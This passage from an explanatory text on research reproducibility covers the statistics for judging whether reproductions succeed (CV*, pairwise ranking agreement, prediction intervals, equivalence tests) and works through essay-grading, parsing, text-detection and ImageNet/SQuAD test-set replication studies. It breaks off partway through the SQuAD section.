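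To measure agreement between findings, Belz defines $P$ as the share of system pairs that the experiments rank in the same order. With more than two experiments, $P$ is computed over every pair of experiments. If there are no ties, Kendall's $\tau$ equals $2P-1$, so unrelated rankings give a $P$ of about 0.5 rather than 0.

These measures can diverge widely, as they do for the essay grader, which has eleven variants and so 55 pairs. Pearson's $r$ between the original scores and those of Arhiliuc and colleagues is 0.95, which looks like a success. $P$ is 0.65, because the two experiments agree on 36 pairs. But 27 of those 36 include at least one of three weak variants that scored below 0.5 both times. Among the eight stronger variants, the two experiments agree on 9 of 28 pairs, which is worse than chance. A team that chose its measure after seeing these results could justify calling the reproduction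 a success or a failure.

$P$ also gives a reversed near-tie the same weight as a reversed large gap. Bestgen's successful set-up ran the original code in Docker, which packages a program with its software environment. The resulting ranking matches the original on 48 of the 55 pairs. Five of the seven mismatches involve variants within 0.01 of each other in both experiments, such as 0.726 against 0.719 originally and 0.722 against 0.723 in the rerun. In the other two, a variant that had trailed by about 0.22 moved slightly ahead. One remedy is to name the pairs that matter beforehand and to treat a pair as tied if its gap is smaller than the spread between repeated runs.

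### The eight essay-grading experiments

Together, the original authors and the four teams produced eight scores for each variant. Here are the scores for the six variants that did not receive the essay's language as an input.

| Experiment | Essay length | Words | Parts of speech | Grammatical relations | Essay-specific features | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vajjala and Rama | 0.428 | 0.721 | 0.726 | 0.703 | 0.449 | 0.693 |
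| Arhiliuc and colleagues | 0.426 | 0.605 | 0.680 | 0.650 | 0.433 | 0.683 |
| Bestgen, macOS | 0.574 | 0.606 | 0.680 | 0.651 | 0.597 | 0.668 |
| Bestgen, Docker | 0.579 | 0.720 | 0.722 | 0.699 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Bestgen, ten shuffled splits | 0.590 | 0.732 | 0.728 | 0.711 | 0.646 | 0.689 |
| Caines and Buttery, original code | 0.574 | 0.606 | 0.680 | 0.651 | 0.597 | 0.659 |
| Caines and Buttery, own code | 0.600 | 0.740 | 0.732 | 0.710 | 0.698 | 0.391 |
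| Huber and Çöltekin, ten seeds | 0.493 | 0.603 | 0.681 | 0.660 | 0.600 | 0.658 |
| **CV\*** | 14.6 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 17.1 | 17.0 |

The essay-specific features include length, vocabulary richness and number of errors. Embeddings are numerical representations of words and characters that a neural network learns during training.

Over all eleven variants and eight experiments, mean CV* is 10.95 and $P$ is 0.66. Belz then divides the experiments into two groups of four:

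| | Mean CV* | $W$ | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset and seed | 8.7 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Different datasets and seeds | 14.9 | 0.51 | 0.56 |

As expected, the more alike the experiments are, the better they agree. But the size of the effect depends heavily on one result. Caines and Buttery rewrote the program in R, and their embedding variants scored about 0.4, while everyone else got between 0.65 and 0.7. Without the two embedding variants, the means are about 10 and 12, and most of the contrast is gone.

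Belz and colleagues also compare the feature types. They conclude that syntactic features (parts of speech and grammatical relations) are particularly reproducible and that embeddings and essay-specific features are particularly hard to reproduce, but the individual scores support a different reading.

Without the rewritten program, the CV* for the embeddings drops from 17 to about 2.5, the lowest of any feature type. Caines and Buttery themselves reached 0.724 after they used wider embeddings and another training algorithm. So the embeddings were easy to reproduce with the original code, and one rewrite went wrong at first.

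The scores for the essay-specific features vary because of a bug. For these variants and for essay length, the original code calculated a macro-averaged F1, which gives every level equal weight, although the paper reported a weighted F1. Arhiliuc and colleagues evidently repeated the mistake, and the other teams corrected it. Without the two faulty scores, CV* for the essay-specific features falls from 17 to about 7. Belz and colleagues mention the bug as a possible cause of the high CV* for essay length. Arhiliuc and colleagues' closest match in the multilingual experiment was for essay length, at 0.426 against 0.428, because both scores were wrongly macro-averaged.

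The word scores fall into two clusters, one around 0.605 and one between 0.72 and 0.74, which Bestgen traced to the order in which the computer read the essay files. The program divides the essays into ten parts and tests on each in turn after training on the other nine. The original code did not shuffle the essays first, so the division depended on the file order, which differs between systems. Some parts contained essays in only one language. When Bestgen made Docker and macOS read the files in the same order, all the scores matched exactly except those of the neural networks. The group with the "same dataset and seed" therefore did not share the same division into training and test data. Huber and Çöltekin varied the seed over ten runs and found a standard deviation of only 0.003 for the word variant, probably because the seed did not affect how the code divided the essays.

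A high CV* did indicate that a variant had a problem, but not what kind of problem, and in this case it had little to do with how reproducible the features were.

The bug also distorted a finding. Vajjala and Rama reported that word sequences beat essay length by 0.25 in Italian (0.827 against 0.578), but they had compared a weighted F1 with a macro-averaged one. Bestgen used the same measure for both, averaged over ten shuffled runs, and got 0.832 against 0.808. The lead fell from 0.17 to 0.03 in German, but only from 0.13 to 0.10 in Czech. Word sequences still score higher in all three languages, so by $P$ nothing has changed, but someone choosing a grader for Italian would now have little reason to use them. One of the original authors, reviewing the reproductions in *REPROLANG 2020 Language Proficiency Scoring Task*, remarked that apparently very minor changes had altered the conclusions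 in some experiments.

Some teams then varied the conditions deliberately. Arhiliuc and colleagues added 5,200 English essays to the training and test data, and every variant scored lower. The part-of-speech variant fell from 0.680 to 0.634, and essay length, which hardly differs between levels in the new essays, fell from 0.426 to 0.308. Huber and Çöltekin trained and tested the program on 1,223 essays from a Cambridge English exam, sorted into three grades. The best macro-averaged F1 was 0.43, compared with 0.66 for Italian and 0.69 for Czech. They suggest that the English task was harder because all the candidates were sitting the same exam and wrote at similar levels. They also suspect that the program had partly been detecting essay topics in the original data, where topic correlates with level.

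Huber and Çöltekin also rewrote the program and tuned its settings. In the original study, a grader trained on German did much better on Italian than on Czech (0.758 against 0.653 at best). After tuning, the best macro-averaged scores were 0.644 on Italian and 0.634 on Czech. None of these experiments had a set score that would count as success, so it is hard to say whether 0.43 on English refutes anything.

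### What counts as a good CV*

Based on results from shared tasks on repeating evaluations, Belz suggests that values below about 12 for human evaluations, and below 1 for automatic metrics, indicate good reproducibility. These thresholds apply only if both experiments score the same set of outputs and every listed property of the evaluation is the same, so they cannot be used to judge whether a reproduction under varied conditions succeeded.

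Just regenerating the outputs is enough to exceed the second threshold. Belz and colleagues compared repeated BLEU evaluations of two versions of a program that simplifies text. BLEU counts word sequences shared with a reference text. Scoring the same outputs with different BLEU scripts gave CV* values of 0.8 and 1.3. When teams regenerated the outputs from the same code and used the same scripts, the values were 2.2 and 6.6. Lorandi and Belz also regenerated outputs and got study averages of 1.15 and 1.40, slightly above the threshold, although all 31 pairwise rankings held. Belz notes that customary values in biology range from under 10 for enzyme tests to over 300 for measuring the amount of a virus.

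The effect of a deliberate change is judged against the spread between unchanged runs. For example, a team might decide that a new metric implementation matters if CV* is at least double the baseline, with five runs for each implementation. The factor of two is arbitrary, but everyone can see it before the runs begin.

CV* is usually the wrong measure of agreement when the test data are new. A tagger that scores 96% on English and 88% on Czech has a CV* of about 9, which mostly reflects how much harder Czech is.

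### Prediction intervals and equivalence tests

QRA++ describes how far apart results are, but not whether chance could account for the distance. Patil, Peng and Leek (2016), in *What Should Researchers Expect When They Replicate Studies?*, start from the uncertainty in both experiments. If the original effect is $d_o$ with standard error $s_o$, and the repeat will have standard error $s_r$, then 95% of repeats should fall within

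$$d_o \pm 1.96\sqrt{s_o^2+s_r^2}.$$

Suppose system A beat system B by 2 points on 1,000 test items, and exactly one of the two was right on 10% of the items. The standard error of the lead is about 1 point. For a repeat on 1,000 new items, the 95% prediction interval for the lead runs from −0.8 to 4.8, so B could win the repeat by half a point without contradicting the original study. With 10,000 new items, the interval still runs from about 0 to 4, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the original study.

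Patil and colleagues applied prediction intervals to a large project that repeated psychology experiments. The press had reported that only 36% of the results replicated, but 77% of the repeated effects fell inside their prediction intervals. They cautioned that many of the original studies were so imprecise that almost any repeat would have been consistent with them.

The formula assumes that both experiments estimate the same quantity and that only sampling differs. If the language or dataset changes too, the variance between languages must also be added under the square root. For the LSTM tagger's lead over the CRF (1.6 points on average, standard deviation 1.75), the predicted range is roughly −1.9 to 5.1 points on a similar corpus in another language. Polish, at −4.3, lies well outside this range, which is a good reason to examine it separately.

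An equivalence test suits the opposite claim, that a change makes no difference large enough to matter. The lack of a significant difference does not establish this, since a small study can easily miss a real one. The researcher first chooses a margin, say 1 point, and accepts equivalence only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −1 and 1. A measured difference of −0.4 with a standard error of 0.3 gives an interval from −0.9 to 0.1 and passes. With a standard error of 0.6, the interval runs from −1.4 to 0.6 and the test is inconclusive, even though the difference is not significant.

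Showing that two versions agree within a small margin takes many test items. If the versions differ in correctness on 10% of items, one needs about 8,600 items for an 80% chance of passing with a 1-point margin, even if their true accuracies are equal. The margin also needs a reason. If the claim is that A beats B by 2 points, a change that removes half of that lead is clearly worth knowing about, so the margin should probably be at most 1 point.

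### On how many datasets does A win?

Claims in machine learning often concern several datasets, and researchers usually count those where method A's lead over method B is statistically significant. This count overstates the evidence, because if A and B were equally good on 27 datasets, one would still expect one or two leads with $p<0.05$. *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2017) proposes a test that limits the chance of claiming too many wins.

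A test of whether A is truly better on at least $u$ of the $N$ datasets multiplies the $u$-th smallest p-value by $N-u+1$. The multiplier is needed because, if A is truly better on fewer than $u$ datasets, at least one of the $u$ smallest p-values arose by chance, and at least $N-u+1$ datasets could have produced it. The number of datasets on which A is declared better is the largest $u$ for which this product, and the product for every smaller $u$, is at most 0.05.

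The table below applies this to p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.2. The last column uses Fisher's method, which combines the $N-u+1$ largest p-values and is valid only if the datasets are independent.

| A is better on at least | Without assuming independence | Fisher's method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 dataset | 4 × 0.001 = 0.004 | below 0.001 |
| 2 datasets | 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 3 datasets | 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 | 0.037 |
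| 4 datasets | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2 |

Simple counting gives three wins, the general method supports two, and Fisher's method supports three. Fisher's method assumes the tests are independent. Separate corpora, each with its own trained model, may come close enough, but several test sets scored with one trained model do not, because an unusually good training run would raise the scores on all of them. Researchers have to choose the method before seeing the p-values, since here the choice determines whether the count is two or three.

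The test treats the datasets as fixed, so "at least two" refers to these four and not to datasets in general. It also gives a large p-value both to a dataset on which B wins by a wide margin and to one with no difference between A and B, so a result like the Polish one needs to be reported separately.

Bestgen applies a similar idea to repeated runs on one dataset. He divides the essays at random ten times, then counts how often the better variant wins and how often its lead is significant. He argues against making the test stricter for each extra division, because this would penalise studies that check more thoroughly. The counts still describe only one collection of essays.

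### Choosing a measure for the claim

| What the study tests | Suitable measure | What to fix beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A value, measured in the same way | Difference in points, with CV* from at least three runs | Direction of the scale; spread between unchanged runs |
| A finding about two systems | Lead with its prediction interval, or an equivalence test | Smallest lead that matters |
| A finding about a ranking | $P$ or Kendall's $\tau$ | Which pairs matter; how large a gap counts as a tie |
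| A finding across datasets | Number of datasets on which A wins | Datasets; whether they are independent |
| A conclusion | No single formula | Which findings would have to hold |

Reproductions under varied conditions mostly test findings and conclusions, and CV* plays a minor part in those tests. Belz argues that CV* gives people a quantitative basis for deciding whether the same conclusions follow, which is fair when the measurement is the same. CV* has also spread beyond NLP. *RecourseBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that tell people what to change to get a different decision from an algorithm, uses CV* for the scores and verifies each method's claims in a separate step.

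Testing a conclusion requires a rule for which results would support it. For the claim that an LSTM is a good default tagger for any language, the rule might be that it beats the CRF on at least 20 of 27 corpora and never trails by more than 2 points. Horsmann and Zesch's results would easily meet the first condition but fail the second because of Polish. A rule with only the first condition would lead to a report of clear success, so the rule should include the worst acceptable loss from the start.

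## Repeating the original result first

Once the measure of agreement is settled, the first experiment should repeat the original with nothing changed on purpose, because the score may drop even then. The essay grader's score dropped for four teams before any of them had changed the essays.

Let $v_o$ be the published score, $v_r$ the score of the same-conditions rerun and $v_c$ the score after the change. Then

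$$v_c - v_o = (v_c - v_r) + (v_r - v_o).$$

The first bracket estimates the effect of the change. The second contains everything else that differs between two laboratories, such as code, library versions, hardware, mistakes and chance. A study that doesn't rerun the original experiment can report only the sum of the two brackets.

### Measuring the change against the rerun

PRPN (Parsing-Reading-Predict Network) is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. It also learns to group the words of each sentence into phrases, without training on parsed sentences. In *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017), its groupings matched those of human experts with an F1 of 70.0 on newspaper sentences of up to ten words. In *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models* (2018), Htut, Cho and Bowman noticed that the original experiment had trained and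 tested PRPN on the same sentences. Older work on the task had done this too, and training did not use the experts' parses, but the overlap made the score hard to trust.

They first ran the published code, with no split between training and test data, and five runs with different seeds averaged 64.7. When they then set test data aside, the average was 63.5. The split lowered the average by about 1.2 points, well within the variation between seeds. If they had started with the split and compared the result with 70.0, they would have seen a loss of 6.5 points and probably blamed it on the original training data.

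The ten-word test still included sentences from the training part of the corpus, so it is not a clean check. The held-out section, which has sentences of every length, is a better test. Htut and colleagues got 26.4 on it without the split and 26.2 with it.

The best of the five runs without a split scored 70.9, so the published 70.0 looks like a good run rather than a typical one. A rule that groups each word with everything to its right scores 61.7. The published result beat this rule by 8 points, but the runs beat it by only 3 on average. A larger version of PRPN, which its designers had tuned for predicting words, supports the original claim better. It averaged 70.5 with the split in place in the tests by Htut and colleagues, and its scores hardly varied between seeds. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) later confirmed that PRPN is strong at this task.

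A missing rerun can also make a change look better than it is. In 2023 Przybyla and colleagues entered AuTexTification, a competition on detecting machine-written text and identifying which of six models wrote it. Their "Hybrid" system combines a fine-tuned language model with measurements of how predictable each word is to several versions of GPT-2, since machine text tends to be more predictable. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) reran the system but got F1 scores that differed from the published ones by 0.008 to 0.070. They therefore used their rerun as the baseline before replacing the language models with newer multilingual ones.

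| Hybrid system | Published | Rerun | Changed | Changed minus published | Changed minus rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, English | 0.740 | 0.788 ± 0.034 | 0.828 ± 0.023 | 0.088 | 0.040 |
| Detection, Spanish | 0.680 | 0.721 ± 0.006 | 0.747 ± 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.026 |
| Attribution, English | 0.576 | 0.580 ± 0.011 | 0.632 ± 0.009 | 0.056 | 0.052 |
| Attribution, Spanish | 0.620 | 0.589 ± 0.003 | 0.639 ± 0.008 | 0.019 | 0.050 |

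The ± figures are standard deviations over three seeds. The new models seem to help detection most when compared with the published scores, but attribution most when compared with the rerun. With $n$ runs of each version, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{(s_r^2+s_c^2)/n}$, where $s_r$ and $s_c$ are the two versions' standard deviations. For English detection, the gain is 0.040 with a standard error of 0.024, so it could easily be chance. For English attribution, the gain is 0.052 with a standard error of 0.008. Skurla and colleagues therefore claim a clear improvement only for attribution.

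The rerun is also an imperfect reference because it used substitutes for two of the original Spanish models, which were no longer available. Its Spanish attribution score was 0.031 below the published one, so part of the 0.050 gain may only recover performance lost by using the substitutes. English attribution is the most reliable result in the table because the rerun almost matches the published score.

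### How much scores vary by themselves

A single rerun gives only one of a range of possible scores. Popović, Arvan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Variation of Results from Different Experimental Conditions*, tried to find out how wide that range is. Two research groups worked on a system from Nisioi and colleagues (2017) that rewrites Wikipedia sentences in simpler English. They kept the data and the 360 test sentences fixed and tested three models: an LSTM, the same LSTM with pretrained word vectors, and a transformer, which they added. One group never managed to install the old software needed to retrain the LSTMs.

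The plain LSTM had a published BLEU score of 84.51. The groups repeated successively larger parts of the experiment:

| What they repeated | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Scoring the original outputs with the original script | 84.51 (one group), 85.60 (the other) |
| Generating new outputs from the original trained model | 86.53, 86.61 |
| Training the model again with 36 different seeds | 84.47 to 89.59, average 87.90 |

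The gap is more than a point even in the first row, where only the computer and its software differ. In the third row, 35 of the 36 new models beat the published score. Either the original run was unlucky or something in the training set-up has changed since.

Nisioi and colleagues reported that adding word vectors to a plain LSTM raised BLEU from 84.51 to 87.50. When one group repeating the work retrained the version with word vectors twice, it scored 87.04 and 88.56, in the middle of the range for the plain LSTM. The original three-point lead seems to have come mostly from a low baseline score, though two runs are limited evidence. Popović and colleagues say only that the differences are too small for clear conclusions.

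The transformer BLEU scores range from 80.32 to 93.74, a spread of 13.42 points. Popović and colleagues attribute the transformer's greater variability to its being complex and harder to train, but this is doubtful. They trained only four transformer models, and much of the spread comes from how they cleaned up the text afterwards. For one set of outputs, deleting the placeholders for unknown words raised BLEU from 80.32 to 86.15 without any new training. Because the spread includes such differences in method, it is not a valid estimate of chance variation.

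They make the same distinction in their own classification. Methodological conditions, such as the type of model or the way of splitting text into words, are choices made to improve performance. Incidental conditions, such as library versions and the computer, are outside the direct control of the system's creators. Arbitrary conditions, such as the seed, are chosen for no particular reason. They advise researchers to record the methodological conditions, control the incidental ones and "abstract away" the arbitrary ones. In practice, abstracting away the arbitrary conditions means averaging over many seeds and reporting the spread (here a CV* of about 1.4) instead of the best score.

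A reproduction under varied conditions should package the software environment once, for example with Docker, and use it for both the rerun and the changed experiment. The random seeds should vary in both. Which conditions are incidental depends on the study's question. If the study asks whether a result holds under a new library version, the library version is one of the conditions being tested.

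The spread between seeds also determines how many runs are enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two versions at the 5% level, one needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,s^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each, where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs. For the simplification LSTM, $s$ is 1.18, so a difference of 2 BLEU points takes about 6 runs of each version and a difference of 1 point about 22. Many studies stop at three.

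Experiments on large language models need repeated runs even when they involve no training. A model's answers can vary even at temperature 0, a setting that should in theory make it give the same answer every time. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a test in which the company Thinking Machines Lab got 80 different answers in 1,000 runs at temperature 0. The answers became identical only when the company made the computation independent of how many requests the machine was processing together. Hosted services, which run a model on the provider's own computers, do not guarantee this.

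*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) repeated each test of an AI agent ten times. Setting the temperature to 0 never reduced the variance and sometimes increased it, and a 3-point gain in a single run could be due to chance alone. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) found that the best of ten reasoning strategies beat its nearest rival in only 77% of head-to-head runs. Results can also vary little between runs. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for software specifications and succeeded about 96% of the time in each of three runs, though scores that close to 100% can't vary much. The size of the variation depends on the task, so researchers have to measure it.

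### When the rerun does not match

Carefully comparing a paper with its code often explains part of the gap. Przybyla and colleagues described a random split between training and validation data, but their public code split the data by topic. The code also lacked the rule for stopping training that the paper described. When Skurla and colleagues ran this code with small repairs, all eight scores they could compare were below the published ones. The Hybrid system got 0.603 on English detection, compared with 0.740 in the paper and 0.810 in their own reconstruction. These three versions of nominally the same system differ by about 0.2, five times the gain they later measured from changing the language models.

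The next step is to ask the original authors for help, with a limit on the time spent. Belz and colleagues describe a study in which Wieling and colleagues tried to reproduce ten papers with available code and data, contacting the authors when they needed help and stopping after eight hours per paper. Of 120 scores, 60 came out the same, 34 differed, and 26 could not be obtained because the run failed or exceeded the time limit.

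If the authors don't answer or don't remember, the researcher can try plausible values for the missing details. This helps show which details matter, but it is a poor way to recover the published number. When the scores from 36 seeds are spread over five BLEU points, a researcher could match almost any score in that range by choosing the right seed. Popović and colleagues compare searching for a good seed to bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order. It is better to choose a few settings the original authors might reasonably have used and make the change under each. If the new language models do better with both the random split and the topic split, it matters little which split the original authors used.

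After that, researchers can reasonably report the gap and go on, as Skurla and colleagues did. Their conclusion then applies to the reconstruction rather than the original system. The report should give the published score, the rerun score and the score under the changed conditions side by side, so that readers can calculate both the reproduction gap and the effect of the change.

The exception is a rerun that doesn't reproduce the finding the change was supposed to test. Przybyla and colleagues reported that adding word frequency and grammar features raised English detection from 0.740 to 0.810. In the three-seed rerun, the average was 0.788 without these features and 0.793 with them, and the latter had a standard deviation of 0.077. There would be little point in testing whether the features also help in a third language, since it isn't clear that they help in English.

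### Models that change or disappear

With hosted models, the original system may no longer exist. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 85 articles from two 2024 software-engineering conferences. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but the experiments ran for only five of the 18. The team repeated each of the five, usually 30 times, and checked whether the published values fell within the range covering 95% of their own results. They reproduced two studies in part and three not at all.

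One of the failures was a study of translating programs between languages with GPT-4. It reported that 79.9% of translations from Python succeeded, but the repeats gave 46% to 55%. The original article did not name the exact version of GPT-4, so it is unclear how much of the gap comes from the model. Another study proposed adding automatically extracted information about a program to the prompt for summarising that program. With a version of GPT-3.5 that was still available, this method still did slightly better than the simpler prompt for Java, but it did worse for Python and PHP.

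Retired models affected at least four of the 18 studies, but missing files affected six and unspecified library versions also affected six. Some studies had more than one of these problems. Better archiving would have made more of these studies reproducible than keeping the models available longer.

Models disappear quickly. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight hosted models by how consistently they identified the rules and conditions in a prompt, and four of them were gone within ten weeks. According to *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026), peer review and publication alone may use up much of a commercial model's supported life, and providers may also update a model without notice. *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) ran all its experiments on one Claude model before the model's retirement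 date, which is the best solution when that date is known.

If the original result can no longer be repeated, the remaining options depend on what the original authors saved. With the raw outputs, one can still change the evaluation or the analysis. Sarkar re-examined seven claims and assumptions from the study without any new measurements, and found that an equally defensible way of merging repeated measurements changed four of the eight rows in the ranking. But saved outputs cannot be used to study new prompts or runs that never worked. One further model had returned nothing usable in 27 attempts, probably because of a time limit in Sarkar's own program, but Sarkar could not check this because the model had been retired. Sarkar recommends publishing the raw outputs and the date of measurement with any ranking.

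If the original model and its outputs are unavailable, a researcher cannot reproduce the published value but can still test the finding. The researcher runs both the original method and the method it was compared with on an available model, then makes the planned change on that model. The result shows whether the method helps on that model, but a different outcome does not prove that the original study was wrong. If the original model is still available, the researcher should start with it. *When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) repeated the published GPT-4 experiment before trying other models.

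Alternating between the baseline and the changed version, instead of running them months apart, also helps because a silent update then affects both about equally. Adding a model with downloadable weights gives later researchers something they can rerun, as long as somebody keeps a copy. The Spanish models in the detection study had downloadable weights, but they also became unavailable.

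## Testing on fresh data from the same source

Once a rerun has established a baseline, the mildest change to the data is to test the same system on new examples collected by the original procedure. Dividing the old examples differently into training and test data takes less work. In both cases the task, the kind of text or image, and the measure stay the same, so a lower score seems to count against the published claim, but it can have several causes.

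Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, break the drop into three parts. Let $S$ be the old test set, $S'$ the new one, and $D$ and $D'$ the much larger pools of possible examples behind them. For accuracy $A$,

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'}).$$

The difference between a system's scores on the old and new test sets has three parts. The first is the amount by which the old test set overstates the system's performance. Researchers try many variants on one test set and keep whichever scores best, so part of the score is luck with those particular examples, and the test set gradually becomes less reliable with reuse. Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in the training data, inflates the old score more directly. The second part is the difference between the pools the two test sets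 were drawn from, since even a faithful copy of the original collection procedure may yield harder items. The third is chance in drawing the new sample, which rarely exceeds one percentage point with 10,000 examples.

A system may score lower on fresh data because repeated tuning has fitted systems to the old test set or because the new items are harder. Comparing many systems can distinguish these causes, which look the same in a single system's results. If tuning is the cause, the newest systems should lose the most, because they come after the most tuning.

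### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet contains photographs in a thousand. Researchers had tuned image classifiers on both for almost ten years, so overfitting from repeated use of the same test sets should have shown up here if anywhere.

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues took new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the dataset, and matched the original mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team took the role of the original student labellers and selected 2,000 images that fit their class. For ImageNet, the team collected candidate images that had been uploaded to the photo site Flickr in about the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw grids of 48 images and selected those that showed a given class. At least ten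 workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included original ImageNet images, so the team could estimate the original distribution of selection frequencies and choose ten new images per class to match it.

They then tested published classifiers from a decade of research on both the old and the new images. These are some of the results:

| Classifier | Old test set | New test set | Drop | Rank, old → new |
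|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 | 1 → 1 |
| CIFAR-10: VGG-15 | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 | 27 → 27 |
| CIFAR-10: random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 | 31 → 31 |
| ImageNet: best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 → 3 |
| ImageNet: ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 → 21 |
| ImageNet: AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 → 64 |

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss amounts to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy from the old one very well. Its slope is 1.69 for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet, so a model one point better on the old CIFAR-10 images is about 1.7 points better on the new ones. If repeated use of the old test sets had led to overfitting, gains on the old images would shrink on the new ones.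 Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

Recht and colleagues also took the slope to mean that better models are more robust, but that conclusion depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. In their own simple model of the data, each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and accuracy is $\Phi$ of the scaled difference between them, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If all images become harder by the same amount, every classifier falls by the same amount on the scale $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$. The seven CIFAR-10 models in their main table all fall by between 0.42 and 0.47 on this scale. The slope above one in raw accuracy is then what a ceiling at 100% produces. The best model made 2.8 times as many errors on the new images as on the original ones, compared with 1.9 times for the weakest. The evidence against wear from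 reusing the test set still holds, since wear should make the newer models fall further on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale. But Recht and colleagues admit that tuning could have inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking just as stable.

Small differences in how the team selected images had a large effect on accuracy. The team built two more ImageNet sets from the same Flickr candidates, again with correct labels. The matched set had an average selection frequency of 0.73, close to the 0.71 they measured for the original images, and accuracy on it fell by 11.8 points on average. Using only images with a frequency of at least 0.7 raised the average frequency to 0.85 and cut the drop to 3.2 points. Using the ten most frequently selected images in each class raised it to 0.93, and accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original. The 14-point range across the three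 sets is about as wide as the accuracy gap between the best and worst convolutional networks that came after AlexNet.

### How matching made the images harder

The matched set was much harder than the original test set even though their selection frequencies agreed. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop in accuracy to noise in those frequencies. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of the share of people who would select an image, and the errors don't cancel out when researchers use these estimates to choose images.

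As an example with invented numbers, suppose that every image is either clear, so that 90% of all workers would select it, or borderline, so that 60% would. Clear images make up 80% of the original test set, because the people who built ImageNet had already filtered it, but only 20% of the raw Flickr candidates. Ten workers judge each image, and we look at the images with exactly eight votes. A clear image gets eight votes with probability 0.194, and a borderline one with probability 0.121.

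| | Clear, eight votes | Borderline, eight votes | True selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 original images | 155 | 24 | 86% |
| 1,000 candidates | 39 | 97 | 69% |

The original images and the candidates have the same observed frequency of 80%, but a candidate with eight of ten votes is usually a borderline image that happened to receive more votes than it normally would. Replacing the original images with these candidates makes the test harder, even though no worker did anything wrong.

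More workers reduce the problem. In the simple model that Engstrom and colleagues analyse, the candidates' true frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ distribution and the original ones Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$. With $n$ workers per image, the matched set is then a mixture in which a share

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

has the intended distribution and the rest looks like unfiltered candidates. For $\alpha=\beta=2$, ten workers give a share of 71% and forty give 91%.

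The real data fit this account. In the first measurement, the matched images had a slightly higher average selection frequency than the originals, but when forty new workers judged each image, the averages were 80.7% for the matched images and 85.2% for the originals. In Recht and colleagues' data, using five workers per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points. When Engstrom and colleagues chose images using five workers' votes, the selection frequency from those votes was 2 to 3 points higher than the frequency from the remaining workers.

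They then estimated what the accuracy drop would have been if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting the new images by the forty-worker frequencies reduced the drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points, which is still too high because forty votes also give a noisy estimate. A standard correction for this bias reduced it to 4.6 points, and a statistical model of the true frequencies reduced it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. Their preferred estimate therefore leaves about 30% of the original drop unexplained. The statistical model relies on assumptions about the shape of the distributions, but even the crudest estimate halves the drop. The remaining drop could come from repeated use of the original test set, some other difference between the images, or both.

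This explanation applies only to ImageNet, since CIFAR-10 had no selection frequencies to match. Recht and colleagues found that people classified CIFAR-10's old and new images about equally well, so the new images seem to be harder for classifiers but not for people.

Anyone who matches new items to old ones on a noisy measurement, whether of rater agreement or difficulty, faces the same problem. They can avoid it by measuring the chosen items again with different raters and comparing those second measurements.

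### New questions for SQuAD

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, contains questions about Wikipedia passages, and the answer to each is a span of text from the passage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD and used them to test more than 100 models from its public leaderboard. Entrants had uploaded their models to a shared platform, so the team could use the original weights and software.

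The fresh Wikipedia set was built from 48 unused articles on the same list of 10,000 as the original, with the text as it stood around June 2016. Crowd workers had the original interface, instructions and time limits. The models' F1 scores, which measure word overlap between the given answer and the right one, differed from the original scores by 1.5 points on average and by at most 2.7 points for 95% of the models.

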